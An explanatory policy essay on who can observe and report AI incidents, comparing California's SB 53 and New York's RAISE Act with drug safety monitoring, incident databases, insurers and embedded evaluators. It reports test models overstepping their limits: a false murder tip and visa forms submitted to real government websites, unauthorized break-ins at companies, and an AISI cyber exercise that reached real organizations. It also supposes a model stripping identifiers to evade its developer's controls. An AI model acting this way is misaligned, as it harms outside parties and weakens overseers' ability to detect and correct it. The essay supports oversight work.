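These laws do little about who observes an incident. When a model misbehaves inside a company, as OpenAI's did at first, usually only the staff can see it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the schedule. The developer still decides what to examine in both states. After a model is released, outsiders see more of what it does, while the developer may see less. Hochul's agreement with legislators would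 have let a developer state the limits of its knowledge when a third party had modified its model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text drops that clause and does not require the third party to report.

In California, protected employees can tell the Attorney General about an incident that managers want to keep quiet, and members of the public can report to the state directly. Both routes are new, and the developer cannot stop, delay or edit the reports. Coverage is limited, however, because the law protects few employees and the public can seldom see the facts that make an incident reportable.

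Developers still do most of the analysis of their own incidents. California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. FDA inspectors found Novo Nordisk's missing cases by comparing the company's own files, which it had to keep for ten years, with the reports it had sent. California's Office of Emergency Services could not make that comparison, because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer's records and does not require the developer to preserve the logs of an incident. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

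Developers' control of the evidence is a bigger concern than their funding of the regulator, because they own the model and the logs and employ the staff who understand them. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, much as drug companies pay user fees to the FDA. But developers will have less leverage over the state than drug companies have over the FDA, because New York sets each developer's share under a permanent law and does not have to renegotiate its commitments with them every five years.

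SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers, the main reporters, to disclose incidents. This duty has some value even without inspectors, because a developer that hides an incident now breaks the law and risks exposure by an employee. The state can learn sooner what the developer knows, but if it receives only the developer's account, it has little means of finding out what the developer missed or left out.

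## A false tip to the Philadelphia police: who can observe an AI incident

On July 18, 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip stayed in the records of a police website for 81 days, and the police did not know that an AI had written it until the model's developer, Anthropic, told them.

### From the test to the apology-free disclosure

Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where the public can submit information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the form as though it might know something about a case. It left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government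 websites* (2026)).

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company admitted, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The false tip therefore resulted partly from this gap and partly from the model's failure to see that it should not use a murder inquiry for a practice exercise.

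The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police have not explained why.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other cases without naming the organizations affected. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days, so a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by at most nine days. The company would have met California's 15-day limit if the state's law had covered such a case.

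Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. It shut down the testing process that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)). It also said it was changing how it trains its models. The police agreed that the damage was limited, but they credited their own safeguards for that. A tip that reached a detective could have wasted hours or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

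The US State Department had a similar experience. On October 8, Anthropic told the department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and the department had not processed any of them. The White House's AI task force responded that prompt notification by AI companies was "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to notify anyone.

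### Records without a label

A patient usually knows which drug she takes, and her insurer has a record of the prescription. The Philadelphia police had a record of the harm but not of its source. If a detective had investigated the tip and found it false, he or she would probably have concluded that a person had lied. The police could not have filed an AI incident report, because they had no reason to think an AI incident had occurred.

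After Anthropic notified them, the police found the submission in their records and confirmed for themselves that it had gone no further. An outside party's records can therefore help check what a developer discloses, but they are little help in finding what it has not disclosed. Neither the police nor the State Department can search old submissions for those sent by a model if nothing in them shows that a model sent them.

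Anthropic's own records also revealed more serious incidents. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026).

Anthropic's first search of those records missed a case. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of the model's actions, from security tests in which the company thought Claude might have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that the missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million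 transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The Philadelphia tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The company had been looking for break-ins, and a false form is a lesser matter, so this doesn't mean the wider search failed. But it shows how much a developer's findings depend on what it searches its logs for, and nobody outside the company could have searched them for anything else.

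In a contrasting case, a government learned of an incident before the developer did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off and a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had the transcripts because it had run the test, but it sees only its own tests. It published its account on August 4, even though it had to admit that its decision to leave the internet connected had played a part. Anthropic published its own analysis 11 weeks later.

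Labeling what AI agents do could help everyone else observe incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses identifiers for agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. If Claude's submission had carried an identifier, the police website could have rejected it, or at least counted it. The police could also have counted agents' harmless visits, which would give the denominator for an incident rate. The weakness is that somebody has to attach the label. A developer could do so for its own tests, but a criminal would remove it, and a model evading its developer's controls might too.

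### Incident databases built from the news

Several organizations already collect reports of AI incidents without relying on developers to submit them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article, through a web form. Editors check each report and decide by hand whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*).

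On March 10, 2025, the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The incidents include 41 Tesla crashes, part of a group of cases in which a large technology company both made and operated the system and its users were harmed. Another 44 are scams, almost all using deepfakes (faked images, video or voices). In cases like these, the harm is public, and the involvement of AI usually is too.

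The counts are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Richards and colleagues note that journalists favor surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of incidents in the news reach the database, and that nearly all of the articles are in English. A few people, most of them current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones became uninteresting or they ran out of time. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and the researchers suspect this reflects the interests of a small group of editors.

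Spontaneous reports about drugs have similar faults, but the FDA's reviewers can ask a manufacturer or doctor for the missing details of a case. The database's editors have no such power. Since 2023 they have tried to record official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that the editors had tagged as responses, and found that only about 3% met the editors' own definition. Most of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or remarks a company made when a journalist or regulator asked.

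The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find news articles about AI harms and group them by event. Russo and colleagues tested software that could automate part of the matching in the AI Incident Database. Automation lets a database keep up with the volume of news, but it cannot add events that no journalist covered. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents may rise even if AI is no more dangerous than before.

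News reports make these databases independent of developers only when someone outside the company can see what happened. A reporter can learn of a car crash from the police or of a scam from its victim, but the Philadelphia tip became news because Anthropic published it. A database entry citing several newspapers' coverage of the tip would look independent, but nearly every fact about the model's role would come from Anthropic.

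### A surge of breaches in Japan

Official statistics avoid some of the bias of news coverage. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, at least eight times the earlier rate. The breached organizations sent these reports, so no AI developer decided whether to send them.

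Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, and the timing fits, since attackers elsewhere were also using AI agents more that autumn. But the regulator counts all breaches, whether or not the attacker used AI. An organization that finds an intruder in its network can often tell what was taken, but may not be able to tell whether a person or a model entered the commands. The count could also rise because a newly discovered flaw in widely used software exposed many organizations at once, or because a breach at one supplier led dozens of its customers to report.

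Suppose that 200 organizations report a breach in a typical month, and that the number rises to 1,600 because AI has made attacks much easier. The regulator's totals would be the same if the increase came instead from a flaw in one popular product, which attackers exploited with ordinary tools. Similarly, suppose the FDA knew that heart attacks had risen in the year a new painkiller went on sale, but did not know who had taken it. The FDA would have good reason to investigate, but little basis for concluding that the painkiller had caused the increase.

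### Who records both use and outcome

Insurance claims help monitor drug safety because they link each patient's prescriptions to any later hospital stays. An equivalent for AI would need a third party with its own reasons to log when people use a system and what happens next.

| Party | What it records about AI use | What it records about harm | Main tie to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business that deploys AI | Which cases the system handled, if it keeps logs | Errors, complaints and losses in its own work | Buys the system and may share the blame |
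| Cloud provider | Customers, computing time, sometimes numbers of queries | Almost nothing | Often an investor in a developer, or a developer itself |
| Insurer | Answers on application forms, if it asks | Losses for which customers claim | Few, unless it also insures the developer |

Businesses that deploy AI come closest, and hospitals have already shown that this can work. Epic, which sells health record software, also sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, a substantially worse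 performance than Epic had reported. The hospital had kept the records to treat its patients, so the researchers did not need Epic's account of how well the model worked.

Such evidence can be contested. Richards and colleagues recount that an Epic spokesperson responded by saying customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which shifted some of the responsibility to the hospitals. A business that deploys AI is independent of the developer, but it may also prefer not to publish a bad result, because its own customers could sue it as well as the developer.

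Confounding would be as much of a problem as it is with drugs. Suppose a bank's AI makes 2 errors per 1,000 customer requests and its staff make 3. If the bank sends the AI mostly simple requests, the AI's overall error rate could be lower even though it makes errors more often than the staff on both simple and difficult requests. An analyst would need to know how hard each request was, and the bank may not have recorded that.

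Cloud providers, which rent out the computers on which most large models run, have a broader view of use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they keep records and help governments verify what AI developers do with large amounts of computing power. Cloud providers could also supply the usage figures that the California report proposed collecting from companies that host models. But they do not normally see what a model did for a customer or whether anyone was hurt. The largest providers are also poorly placed to act as a check on AI developers, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Google also develops leading models.

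Insurers have the opposite gap. A company that insures businesses against cyberattacks or lawsuits learns about losses when customers file claims, and it has a financial interest in finding the cause, but it may not know which AI systems those customers use. It could ask them once a year. Suppose it insures 10,000 firms that use AI agents and 10,000 that do not, and 2% of the second group suffer a costly intrusion each year. If agents doubled the risk, there would be about 600 claims a year, and the 65 cases needed to detect the doubling would arrive in about six weeks. Detecting a doubling would take more than 20 years for a loss that normally strikes one firm in 10,000 each year.

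By then the developer would have long since replaced the model. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, but developers replace or alter their models every few months, so the group of "users of this system" keeps changing. Analysts could pool several versions to get enough cases, but they might then blame a new model for the faults of an old one. Insurers would also stop seeing AI losses that their policies exclude. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

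None of these parties would have detected the Philadelphia tip. The police had not bought an AI system, no business had deployed one on its website, and nobody made an insurance claim. Third-party records could help a great deal in detecting routine harms from AI in use, such as bad loan decisions or missed diagnoses. But to detect a model misbehaving during its developer's own tests, someone has to be able to see those tests.

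### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026 a few outsiders have had that opportunity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

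This is closer to the source than any incident database or insurer can get. There is also some evidence that it helps, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because having to hand over transcripts to METR made it look at them again.

But six people cannot read every transcript. If each read 1,000 a day, they would need about 220 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched, and more than four years to read even the 9.2 million that its first scan picked out. They will have to use software to choose what to read. If they use the company's own search tools, they may miss the same things those tools miss, so it matters whether they can write and run their own searches.

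The comparison with bank examiners makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are. Examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to open its books, and the bank cannot pick them or limit what they examine, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. However, METR can publish its findings, while American bank examiners keep theirs confidential.

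*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may also face a conflict of interest when a developer pays them or buys their other services. It cites minimum conditions that a group of outside evaluators has proposed for independent work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Such rules could keep an evaluator honest once it has access. They would not help one that a company had decided not to invite back, and an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to be tactful.
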